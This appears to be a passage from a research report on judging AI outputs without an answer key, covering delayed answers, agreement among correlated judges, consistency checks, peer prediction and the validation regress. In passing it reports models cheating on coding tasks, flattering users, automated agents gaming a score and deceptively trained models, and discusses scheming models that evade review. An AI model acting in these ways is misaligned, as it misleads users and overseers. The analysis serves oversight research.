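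Wen, Si and colleagues built a test of this kind in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). Each question describes two research ideas, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asks which performed better on a set of benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea came out after GPT-4.1's training cutoff. GPT-4.1 initially got about 52% of them right. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for finding older papers, it got 77% right.

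The team also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 specialists, five for each topic. The specialists' majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. Individual specialists agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins. Anyone who had not seen the results might still have taken that agreement as a sign of competence.

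The ground truth in this test comes from results tables in conference papers. A model extracted the results and students checked them. Cross-checking found that 11% of the labels were wrong in the first of four rounds and 2.5% in the last. The tables may also mislead, since researchers often put more effort into tuning their own method than into tuning its rivals. A system could also learn what gets published instead of what works. A smaller test on unpublished projects gives some protection against this. It used 35 ideas that researchers had carried out for another study, and the system was 63.6% accurate.

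Accuracy in predicting results also needs to be compared with a baseline. *TasteVal* (2026) has models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments in the same series. Repeating the best score so far gives an average error of 0.56 times the typical change from one experiment to the next. A prediction can therefore be fairly close without any insight into the experiment.

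A laboratory could avoid most of the leaks by asking the model for a prediction before running each experiment, when nobody has the answer yet. Many AI experiments take hours or days, so the wait for the result would be short.

### Open problems with a checker

When nobody has solved a mathematical problem, a proposed solution "cannot be graded against a known answer", as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They therefore require models to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied all 68, and they were still open in August 2026.

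A program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture from permitted axioms. One still has to trust Comparator, the core of Lean and the sandbox they run in. Epoch AI concedes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false proofs to get through extremely rarely. A person also has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about an earlier set of Lean proofs from OpenAI. For 18 of the 68 conjectures, an AI wrote the formal statement and Bloom checked it.

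Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other models resolved none. Astra reached a total of five in further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's public page. Published solutions may enter the training data of later models, so Epoch AI can leave those problems out when comparing such models.

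These scores measure whether a model can solve problems, not whether anyone can oversee it. Once a proof is in Lean, a computer can check it, so nobody needs an overseer. The problems would test oversight if judges had to assess a model's written argument before anyone had translated it into Lean. The translation can take a lot of work. An OpenAI model's proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

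One could also ask judges whether they expect a conjecture to be true. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that certain infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable can still need infinitely many colours, however strictly one defines "almost". Astra proved that under a sufficiently strict definition, three colours are always enough. Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931, so anyone who had bet on it then would have waited 95 years for the result.

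Many conjectures may take longer still. A failed attempt doesn't show whether a conjecture is true, and Lean's axioms may not be enough to prove or disprove it. The First Proof project avoids this by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so the answers are hidden rather than delayed. It relies on people to grade the proofs, and in its second round thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions.

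### Faults that users discover

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks suggests testing auditing agents on already released models and comparing their findings with the faults people discovered after release. For instance, an agent could audit Claude Sonnet 3.7, which turned out to cheat on coding tasks, or the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

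In this case, the ground truth comes from users' complaints and developers' investigations of them. These are good evidence that a fault exists, since people have seen it in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that the model has no other faults. Users can see flattery in their own conversations, but they might never notice a model subtly weakening safety research.

Like a backtest, an audit of an old model can also be skewed by hindsight. A recent auditing agent's training data may include reports of GPT-4o's flattery, which would show the agent what to look for. A cleaner test would be to audit each new model before release, seal the report, and compare it with what users find over the following year.

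Such a comparison would have to include the faults that the developer fixed because of the audit, since users will never see those. Suppose the auditor finds nine real faults before release and users later discover six others. The auditor's recall was then at most 60% (nine of 15), and lower if there are faults that nobody has discovered. Even this upper bound is a considerable improvement on knowing only the recall for planted traits, but the developer has to release the model to get it.

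### Whether training on these questions helps with the rest

Questions whose answers arrive later can also serve as training data. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion of Redwood Research's post, one participant argued that some superhuman tasks have workarounds that give objective answers, and gave predicting research results as an example. Developers could train agents on these tasks, and the methods that work might generalise to tasks without objective answers.

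Another participant doubted that more training environments would solve the problem unless people designed them specifically for it. Developers can keep scoring models against human results as long as people do better work. Once models consistently do better research than people, people become the weak supervisor and can no longer reliably tell how good the work is, or whether the model is doing as well as it could. The first participant asked whether the other meant that methods discovered on one series of tasks would fail on others. So they mainly disagreed about transfer, which experiments can partly measure.

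*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found some transfer between research settings. It used over 2,600 records of experiments from nine settings, all concerned with training or running AI models. Models used what they had learned from past experiments to choose new ones. The best improvement they achieved rose by 15.8% with knowledge from the same setting and by 11.6% with knowledge from other settings. Most of the benefit therefore carried over, but researchers could measure the results in all nine settings.

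Results are less encouraging for methods that aim to steer models on tasks people can't supervise. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods, including training on easy examples in the hope that the model generalises to hard ones. They built datasets around three difficulties they expect in realistic use, and no method performed reliably well on all three.

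Bowkis and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if transfer were good. A developer could train a model to predict the results of honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design a test that shows whether another model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the model may just learn to predict a flawed measurement. Every prediction could be checked against a result, and many would be right, but the developer might still not have a better test for honesty.

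### Questions that never resolve

The questions that resolve are often the convenient ones. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises major forecasting benchmarks for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Paleka and colleagues recommend that backtests use only questions for which somebody could confirm any possible answer by the time of the test. This prevents the time traveller's leak but restricts the test to questions that resolve quickly.

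Suppose an overseer makes 1,000 judgements, 600 of them resolve, and 540 of those are right. The overseer's accuracy on resolved questions is 90%. If c is the number of correct judgements among the other 400, then

overall accuracy = (540 + c) / 1,000

Nothing in the data restricts c, so it can be anything from 0 to 400, and overall accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Collecting more judgements doesn't narrow this range as long as 40% of them stay unresolved.

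Assuming that the overseer is equally accurate on both groups gives a single figure of 90%. That assumption would be reasonable if chance determined which questions resolved, but the easier ones often resolve first. If the overseer is right only half the time on the unresolved questions, overall accuracy is 74%. The range is wider for the Erdős problems. A judge who had guessed the answers to all 68 in August would have had a score on 17 of them by the end of October, leaving a range of 75 percentage points for overall accuracy.

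Delayed answers help most with the first of the three reasons for missing feedback, where reviewers can't tell whether an output is right. If events or a computer will eventually settle the question, the output can be scored even if no reviewer could follow the reasoning. When feedback is missing because the outcome comes late or is dangerous to observe, the design works only if waiting is safe. Delayed answers don't supply a standard where people haven't agreed on one. Someone could ask Bob in five years whether he is glad he voted for Alice, and his reply would resolve a forecast about what he will say, but it wouldn't settle whether that later opinion is the one that should count.

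It isn't safe to wait and see whether the verdict on the next model is correct. If reviewers wrongly conclude that a model isn't scheming, they may find out through a catastrophe. If they are right, they never get final confirmation, because a model that has behaved well so far might still be waiting for an opportunity. A record of past verdicts can look good for the same reason. If each new model had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a reviewer who approved every model without reading anything would still have about a 60% chance of a perfect record after 50 releases.

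## Measuring accuracy without an answer key

An experimenter who never learns the right answers can still compare several judges' verdicts on the same questions. If that comparison shows how often each judge is right, then it is false that researchers can measure success only against a standard that tracks correctness, which is step 1 of the argument. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because doctors often can't be certain whether a patient has a disease and so can't simply count how often a new test is wrong.

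### Two tests for tuberculosis

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, evaluated a new skin test for tuberculosis, the Tine test, against the standard Mantoux test, which also made mistakes at an unknown rate. Treating every Mantoux result as correct would have counted some of the Mantoux test's mistakes against the Tine test, so they instead used results from two groups of people who had taken both tests: 555 in an American school district and 1,322 in a study at a sanatorium.

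In each group, a person could be positive on both tests, negative on both, positive only on the Tine test, or positive only on the Mantoux test. These four counts add up to the size of the group, so only three are independent, which makes six for the two groups. There are also six unknowns: the false positive and false negative rates of each test, and the share of each group with tuberculosis. Hui and Walter could therefore solve for all of them. They estimated that the Tine test missed 3.1% of cases and gave a false alarm for 1.6% of healthy people. The figures for the Mantoux test were 3.4% and 0.7%.

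The equations have a second solution that fits the data equally well. In it, the people who seemed ill are healthy and both tests are nearly always wrong. Hui and Walter used prior knowledge to rule this solution out, since a standard test that was usually wrong would have had no practical value.

They also had to assume that each test had the same error rates in both groups, and that the two tests' errors were independent among people who were ill and among people who weren't. They thought independence was reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests on the arm, so both might easily miss a patient whose skin doesn't react. The sanatorium study included 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by growing the bacteria. Among them, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates.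 This is good evidence that the method worked here, but it comes from ground truth. The test results alone couldn't be used to check the assumptions, because they provided only six numbers and all six were needed to estimate the six unknowns.

Dawid and Skene published a similar method for human raters in 1979. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* illustrates a related approach with elbow X-rays.

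### Three judges and no labels

In the simplest case, three judges answer the same yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Each judge is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. Code yes as +1 and no as −1, and for each judge let

b = 2 × accuracy − 1

A judge's b is the average product of the judge's answer and the correct answer. This product is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when the judge is wrong, so a perfect judge has a b of 1 and someone who tosses a coin has a b of 0.

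An experimenter without an answer key can't calculate that average, but can multiply two judges' answers together. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Call its average a12 for judges 1 and 2. Multiplying both answers by the correct answer leaves the product unchanged, because the correct answer times itself is always 1. So a12 is also the average of two terms multiplied together, one for whether judge 1 is right and one for whether judge 2 is right. Because the errors are independent, that average equals the product of the two separate averages:

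a12 = b1 × b2

a13 = b1 × b3

a23 = b2 × b3

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

b1² = (a12 × a13) / a23

Suppose the judges' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, so their values of b are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The experimenter sees only that judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The average products are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives b1² = 0.64, so b1 is 0.8 and judge 1's accuracy is 90%, which is correct. The same calculation works for the other two judges.

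But b1 could also be −0.8. The judges would then be right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and would agree just as often as before. As with the tuberculosis tests, the experimenter needs some other reason to believe the judges are better than chance.

### A blind spot that all three share

Now suppose that all three judges are wrong on the same 20% of questions and behave as before on the rest. They always agree on the shared 20%, so the average product for judges 1 and 2 becomes

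0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.584

The other two averages become 0.456 and 0.392. The formula now gives accuracies of about 91%, 85% and 78%, but the true figures are 72%, 64% and 56%. The blind spot lowers every judge's accuracy but raises every estimate, because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

People worry that human reviewers judging a safety argument will share blind spots. AI judges learn from much of the same text, though they may seem more varied because different companies build them.

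*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong option at random. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both gave the right answer would then be counted as sharing an error. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. More accurate judges may therefore be less independent, even though they make fewer mistakes.

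The correlation also distorts scores when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepts their wrong answers when it would have made the same mistakes. It also underestimates the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejects their correct answers when its own answer is wrong. This second bias matters for an overseer weaker than the system it judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to estimate the judge's error rates on examples that people have labelled and use them to correct the score. This requires reliable labels for comparable examples.

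Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a whole panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of effectively independent votes among k judges is

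k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of items, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

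Many of the items were ambiguous because Kohli chose equal numbers with low, moderate and high disagreement among people. Some of the models' errors may therefore be defensible readings of the sentences. But the panel was also worth only two to two and a half independent votes on three other datasets, including one where its accuracy was 93%. Dawid and Skene's method and a weighted vote closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct labels.

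A single judge can be more accurate than a majority vote, but nobody can identify the best judge from the votes alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. The researchers identified that model by scoring all 15 against the correct answers. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the votes alone don't show which models were right on a given question.

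Statisticians can instead try to model the dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which a method that assumes independence assigns almost all the probability to the wrong answer, even though it uses the correct accuracy for each judge. The paper also proves that adding judges may not fix this. If the judges sometimes all lean the wrong way, the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence and gets a fixed share of answers wrong however many judges there are.

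Balasubramanian and colleagues' method estimates which judges tend to vote together and adjusts for it. It did better than the older methods on three real tasks: judging relevance, toxicity and summaries. However, they could only know this by comparing the results with labels.

### Catching a model in a contradiction

One can also compare a single judge's answers with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a forecaster who thinks Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. The forecaster must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second forecast is 40%, at least one of the two is wrong, and anyone can see this without knowing anything about football. In general, a consistency check uses a rule of the form

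if the questions are related in way P, the correct answers must be related in way Q

An answer that nobody can check may still belong to a set of answers that cannot all be correct. To recognize the conflict, people only have to understand the rule that the answers break.

Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. They rotated or reflected 200,000 such positions and compared the program's evaluations before and after, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for about a fifth of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. In another test, the program's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move the program had recommended.

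Large errors were rare, but a targeted search found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Letting the program examine eight times as many positions before answering reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. So these checks can find mistakes in a superhuman system and show whether a change makes them rarer, which goes against a strict reading of step 1.

Consistency checks can't show how accurate the system is. Suppose a model judges 1,000 statements and their negations as true or false, and contradicts itself on 200 of the pairs. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one error, so at least 200 of the 2,000 answers are wrong and accuracy is at most 90%. In each of the other 800 pairs, the model may be right about both statements or wrong about both, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. If it had never contradicted itself, the range would be from 0% to 100%.

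People can also be consistently wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), human annotators labelled 100 test examples for a task at which language models far outperform people. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. Conversely, a model can be accurate but inconsistent. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but was consistent across logical rewordings for only 60.3% of them. GPT-5.4 had the same accuracy but was consistent for 86.6%. The contradictions reveal errors on the reworded questions that the accuracy figures don't include, but nobody could have guessed those figures from the contradictions.

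Some rules are also more informative than others. For example, a model that accepts that every golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal should also accept that every golden retriever is a mammal. It breaks this rule only if it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, so a model that answered at random would still satisfy the rule seven times out of eight. Random answers would satisfy a second rule, that a statement and its negation can't have the same answer, only half the time. The first rule scores about 0.19 and the second scores 1 on the scale of informativeness in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026). A high rate of consistency may therefore mean only that the rules were easy to satisfy.

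### Scoring answers against other answers

*Peer prediction* comes from a branch of economics that studies how to reward people for honest reports when nobody can verify them. It relies on the idea that honest, informative answers help to predict other people's answers, because all of them depend partly on the truth. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely a second participant is to give a particular answer, first without seeing the first participant's answer and then after seeing it. The first participant's score is

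log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer)

If the expert's estimate rises from 25% to 50%, the score is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. If the first answer makes the expert less able to predict the second, the score is negative. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants, so each answer gets a score without anyone knowing which answers are correct.

A standard theorem shows that each participant then does best by being honest, if the others are honest and everyone has the same prior beliefs about how the answers are related. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. They prove an approximate version of the theorem for participants and experts with different beliefs, if both groups are large and their members are drawn independently from the same population.

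In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters became less accurate after training on 50,000 deceptive answers. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. This worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times.

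That result is striking for anyone who wants weak overseers to supervise strong systems. But the participants in the training experiment were four copies of one model, only one of which had been told to deceive, so the liar's answers were poor predictors partly because the other three were trying to be honest. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not cover participants who coordinate their lies. If they all swapped yes and no, for example, an expert who had learned the code could predict their answers as well as before. This is the same ambiguity as the second solution for the three judges.

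Peer prediction can reward shared mistakes even if nobody lies. The theorem makes it worthwhile for participants to report what they believe, but a false belief that they all hold also helps them predict each other's answers. The method can therefore reward honesty without showing that the honest answers are true. Qiu and colleagues tested whether their training improved accuracy by using the correct answers they had otherwise set aside.

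### An automated researcher's consistency score

Ground truth returned in a similar way in the April 2026 weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, where the student predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred. One agent's method reached a PGR of 0.93, and most of its training signal came from consistency. It worked as follows:

1. Show the student each pair of replies in both orders, and look inside the model for a pattern of activity that reverses when the order changes. Finding this pattern requires no labels.
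2. Decide which end of the pattern means "better". Consistency can't settle this, so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak model's labels.
3. Train the student mainly on pairs where the pattern and the weak label agree.
4. Make small random changes to the student, and move it in the direction that makes its preferences more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places.

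For step 4, the method used 200 unlabelled examples at a time. A student scored well if its predictions were consistent when the replies were swapped. For example, it might give reply A a 95% chance of being better when A came first, and reply B a 5% chance when B came first. The final predictions combined 16 separate runs.

A student that always confidently preferred the longer reply, or even the worse one, would get a perfect consistency score. The score of 0.93 is impressive because the student's consistent preferences turned out to match people's. But the agents learned this only from the remote scorer, whose labels also helped them select this consistency signal from many possible ones.

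Canavan and colleagues show how a similar signal can pick out the wrong distinction. One of their datasets contains political statements labelled for factual correctness and political stance. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, most methods that used no labels for the task classified the statements by stance instead, because stance was the more prominent difference to the model. Both distinctions are perfectly consistent, so the consistency score does not favour the intended one. The team also used correct labels to decide which end of each unsupervised pattern meant "true". The automated researcher's method used weak labels instead, which are enough if they are right more often than not.

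Consistency helps even less when the standard itself is missing. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a deliberately impossible task, in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. A model could judge poems with perfect consistency and still have no way to discover this preference. Similarly, no amount of consistency among Bob's advisers would determine what kind of society Bob wants.

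### Which assumptions can be tested

All these methods replace the answer key with an assumption about errors. Some of those assumptions have consequences that an experimenter can check without labels. With four judges, for instance, there are six pairs but only four unknown accuracies. If the judges' errors are independent, then

a12 × a34 = a13 × a24 = a14 × a23

If the earlier example had a fourth judge with 60% accuracy and no blind spot, all three products would be 0.0384. If all four judges are wrong on the same 20% of questions, the products differ, at about 0.154, 0.135 and 0.129, so the experimenter can tell that something is wrong. Similarly, a third group of people would have given Hui and Walter nine numbers for seven unknowns, so they could have checked whether their assumptions fit.

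Such checks are not very reliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated about half a million sets of results from four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Three common checks detected some problem in 65% to 74% of cases, but they identified the right pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time and much more often picked the two independent tests. Assuming independence typically overstated the two related tests' ability to detect the disease by about 9 percentage points, and sometimes by nearly 40.

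An experimenter who detects dependence could include it in the model, but this adds more unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that the data may then contain too little information for a unique answer. More judges or more groups of patients can help, but one ambiguity would remain.

Suppose that the three judges are all right on the shared 20% of questions instead of all wrong. They still agree on every one of those questions, so every pattern of agreement stays the same:

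| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from agreement | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| True accuracy if all are wrong on the shared questions | 72% | 64% | 56% |
| True accuracy if all are right on the shared questions | 92% | 84% | 76% |

The estimates are nearly correct in one case and far too high in the other. Asking more questions or adding judges who share the same 20% would not help. The experimenter can tell that the judges agree more than independent judges would, but not whether they agree because the questions are easy or because they all make the same mistake.

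Step 1 is therefore false as a general claim, since agreement alone can reveal accuracy when errors are independent and judges are better than chance. But people fear shared errors on the target problem, and we can't rule those out from the votes. A developer can make independence more plausible by choosing judges that work in unrelated ways, like the X-ray and the blood test. For the safety argument, these might be a specialist who reads the document and a tool that examines the next model's internal activity. Their blind spots might still overlap, and the most direct way to check is to test both on cases with known answers.

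## What would count as escaping the paradox

Testing a specialist and an interpretability tool on cases with known answers would show how often they make the same mistake there, but the developer needs to know how often they would both be wrong about a safety argument that nobody can check. Showing that the known cases are a good guide to this seems to require knowing which verdicts on such arguments are wrong, and anyone who knew that would not need the known cases. This is the *validation regress*, in which showing that a proxy task is a good stand-in seems to require ground truth on the target problem.

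Bowkis and colleagues encounter the regress when they discuss training agents on easier tasks, hoping the skill will carry over. They write that "you cannot directly measure generalisation if you cannot evaluate performance on the true task". Yet most of the projects on their research list need a proxy "where the ground truth is known".

These two positions are compatible. A proxy with known answers can show that an oversight method fails, or that non-experts do better with one method than with another. It can't show on its own that the better method will also be better on the target problem. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to establish that. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or they could learn to evaluate the true task and check the proxy against it. But evaluating the true task would take an oversight method that people can trust, and the obvious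 way to test whether they can trust it is to try it on a proxy with known answers.

They also split the link between proxy and target into parts. Good performance on the proxy has to indicate good performance on the true task, and both this link and the performance have to hold when the agent moves from training to real use. They worry less about that move, because a developer can keep training the agent on data from real use. But if people can't supervise the task, this further training would also lack a reliable score.

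### Gravitational waves and thermometers

The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar regress in *Changing Order* (1985). He studied physicists trying to detect gravitational waves around 1970. Joseph Weber reported signals far stronger than most of his colleagues thought possible, and other groups built detectors and found nothing. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but the right result depended on whether strong waves were reaching the Earth, and physicists needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this the *experimenter's regress*. He contrasted the detectors with a certain kind of laser, which anyone could tell was working because its beam vaporised concrete.

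Some physicists tested their detectors with artificial pulses of known strength. Weber could reply that real waves might have a different shape, and the same doubt applies to planted flaws, which may not resemble natural ones. Most physicists rejected Weber's results within a few years, and Collins argued that the experiments alone had not forced them to. The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed, arguing that they had good reasons to reject the results, including mistakes they had found in Weber's analysis. If Franklin is right, scientists facing this kind of regress can lack a decisive test and still have enough evidence to reach a sensible verdict.

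Thermometry is a more encouraging case. The philosopher Hasok Chang explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) that checking whether mercury expands evenly as it warms requires a thermometer already known to be accurate, because the mercury's length has to be compared with the true temperature. People started from sensation, which is enough to tell boiling water from ice. Simple instruments agreed with sensation in the clear cases and were steadier, so people gradually trusted the instruments where the two conflicted. They also found that melting ice and boiling water give nearly constant readings, which provided fixed points for a scale.

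In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. A body can't have two temperatures at once, so if two thermometers give different readings for it, at least one is wrong. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while the readings of air thermometers still matched when Regnault varied their construction, so he preferred air. The matching readings did not prove that air thermometers were accurate, but physicists later defined temperature without reference to any particular substance, and could then calculate how far off air thermometers were.

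Several things made this possible. Everyone started with the same rough standard, and anyone could recheck a fixed point by boiling water again. A wrong reading did little harm, so investigators could return to the same range with a better instrument. The way mercury expanded also did not depend on which results would impress Regnault.

Only part of this carries over to the safety argument. People have a rough standard, since reviewers agree about obvious mistakes, and they can compare unrelated methods. But there is no equivalent of boiling water, because nobody can produce on demand a highly capable model that everyone knows is not scheming. A wrong reading could also be catastrophic, and a model that researchers train on their approval may learn to produce whatever gets a good reading on their instruments.

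### What "escape" could mean

People who argue about whether the paradox has a solution may mean different things by "solution." The most demanding solution would produce valid evidence about a task for which nobody ever has the answers, as Regnault arguably did.

Another response is to show that the argument rests on an equivocation, so there is no paradox. The difference between what the overseer and the experimenter can evaluate supports this response, but it doesn't provide evidence about mistakes that no specialist has thought of.

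A more modest aim is to narrow the gap between proxy and target while accepting that some of it will remain. Most practical proposals have this aim. It's unfair to dismiss them for leaving a gap, but a developer who relies on them should not claim to have closed it.

### Four tests for evidence without answers

A proposal for the most demanding kind of escape should pass four tests, which are this report's own and not a standard the field has adopted.

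1. Nobody has the answers while anyone is choosing the methods.
2. The result could have come out badly.
3. The researchers state the link to the target problem and test it separately.
4. The evidence holds when training or selection has optimised the outputs to look right.

The first test is necessary because labels can affect an experiment in many ways even if the overseer never sees them. Sealing the answer key prevents much of this, and using questions whose answers don't exist yet prevents more.

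The second test follows from how evidence works. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the model is safe after a result = odds before × P(result if safe) / P(result if unsafe)

Suppose a developer thinks that a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If a safe model would pass an audit 95% of the time and an unsafe one 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to just 51%. If an unsafe model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises that probability to about 90%. To know these pass rates for the target problem, though, the developer needs some reason to think that they resemble the rates measured on a proxy.

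The link needs its own test, because otherwise the regress only moves into an unexamined assumption. For example, the link might be that overseers fail in the same way on long arguments as on short ones. Researchers can test this up to the longest arguments that specialists can check, and should say that they are assuming it holds for longer ones.

The fourth test is necessary because a check that works on ordinary mistakes may fail when something searches for mistakes that pass it. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of flawed arguments. A single flawed argument has a 5% chance of getting through. If a training process tries 100 flawed arguments and the reviewer's chances of catching them are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

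1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

and training will then reward the argument that did.

A computer-checked proof of an open conjecture comes close to passing all four tests, but only because the checker is a source of ground truth. Regnault's comparisons of thermometers passed the first two tests, and later physicists tested the link. The fourth test did not apply to his work because nothing was trying to make a bad thermometer look good.

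### A theory that predicts generalisation

One of the two routes Bowkis and colleagues suggest is to understand how training produces a model's behaviour. Researchers might then be able to predict what a model will do on a task even if they can't evaluate it there.

But theory still needs proxies. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, a post by Richard Juggins, points out that even a purely theoretical account of superintelligence draws on a picture of the world learned from observations containing no superintelligence. Juggins wants theories to predict what will happen when a model gains a particular ability, and to build up a record of good predictions on past models. He doesn't expect anything as compact as a law of physics, because AI systems are too complex.

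Such predictions can easily pass the first two tests if researchers write them down before the results come in. The link to the target is the assumption that the same theory will still hold for models beyond human ability, and a good record on weaker models can't establish this. Juggins gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, which described the planets well but got Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. Astronomers tried to save the law by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, but general relativity later explained the orbit without one. They could at least see that Mercury wasn't where the law predicted. If a theory of generalisation first fails on outputs that nobody can evaluate, researchers may see no sign of the error.

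Carlsmith is more hopeful about how far testable theory can go. He counts relativity as a conceptual advance that people can evaluate, because it made predictions they could check by observation, and he doubts that anyone needed much untestable theory to build rockets or nuclear reactors. But rocket engineers could learn from a failed launch and try again, so the example supports combining theory with feedback much more than replacing feedback with theory.

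A theory would also need to predict how optimisation affects errors. Current understanding falls well short of that, since Wen and colleagues did not foresee how their own agents would game a fairly simple score.

### Extending a trend

Researchers wouldn't need a full theory if success changed predictably as tasks got harder. *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can evaluate only the first two. Researchers could train an AI on level one, test it on level two, and use the result as evidence about level three. The same approach could work for the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it judges. Researchers would measure the overseer's success at several gaps and extend the curve to larger ones.

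The measured part can pass the first two tests. Researchers could predict success at the largest gap they can score before anyone looks at the labels, and the prediction could turn out wrong. The difficulty is that many curves fit the same points. Suppose an overseer is right 94%, 90% and 86% of the time at gaps of one, two and three units. A straight line through these points is

success = 98 − 4g

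where g is the gap and success is a percentage. The following curve passes through the same three points:

success = 98 − 4g − 0.1 × (g − 1)(g − 2)(g − 3)

At a gap of four, the line predicts 82% and the curve 81.4%, so an experiment at that gap probably couldn't distinguish them. At a gap of ten, the line predicts 58% and the curve 7.6%. There is no particular reason to expect this curve, but it shows that a successful prediction one step ahead is weak evidence of what happens six steps later.

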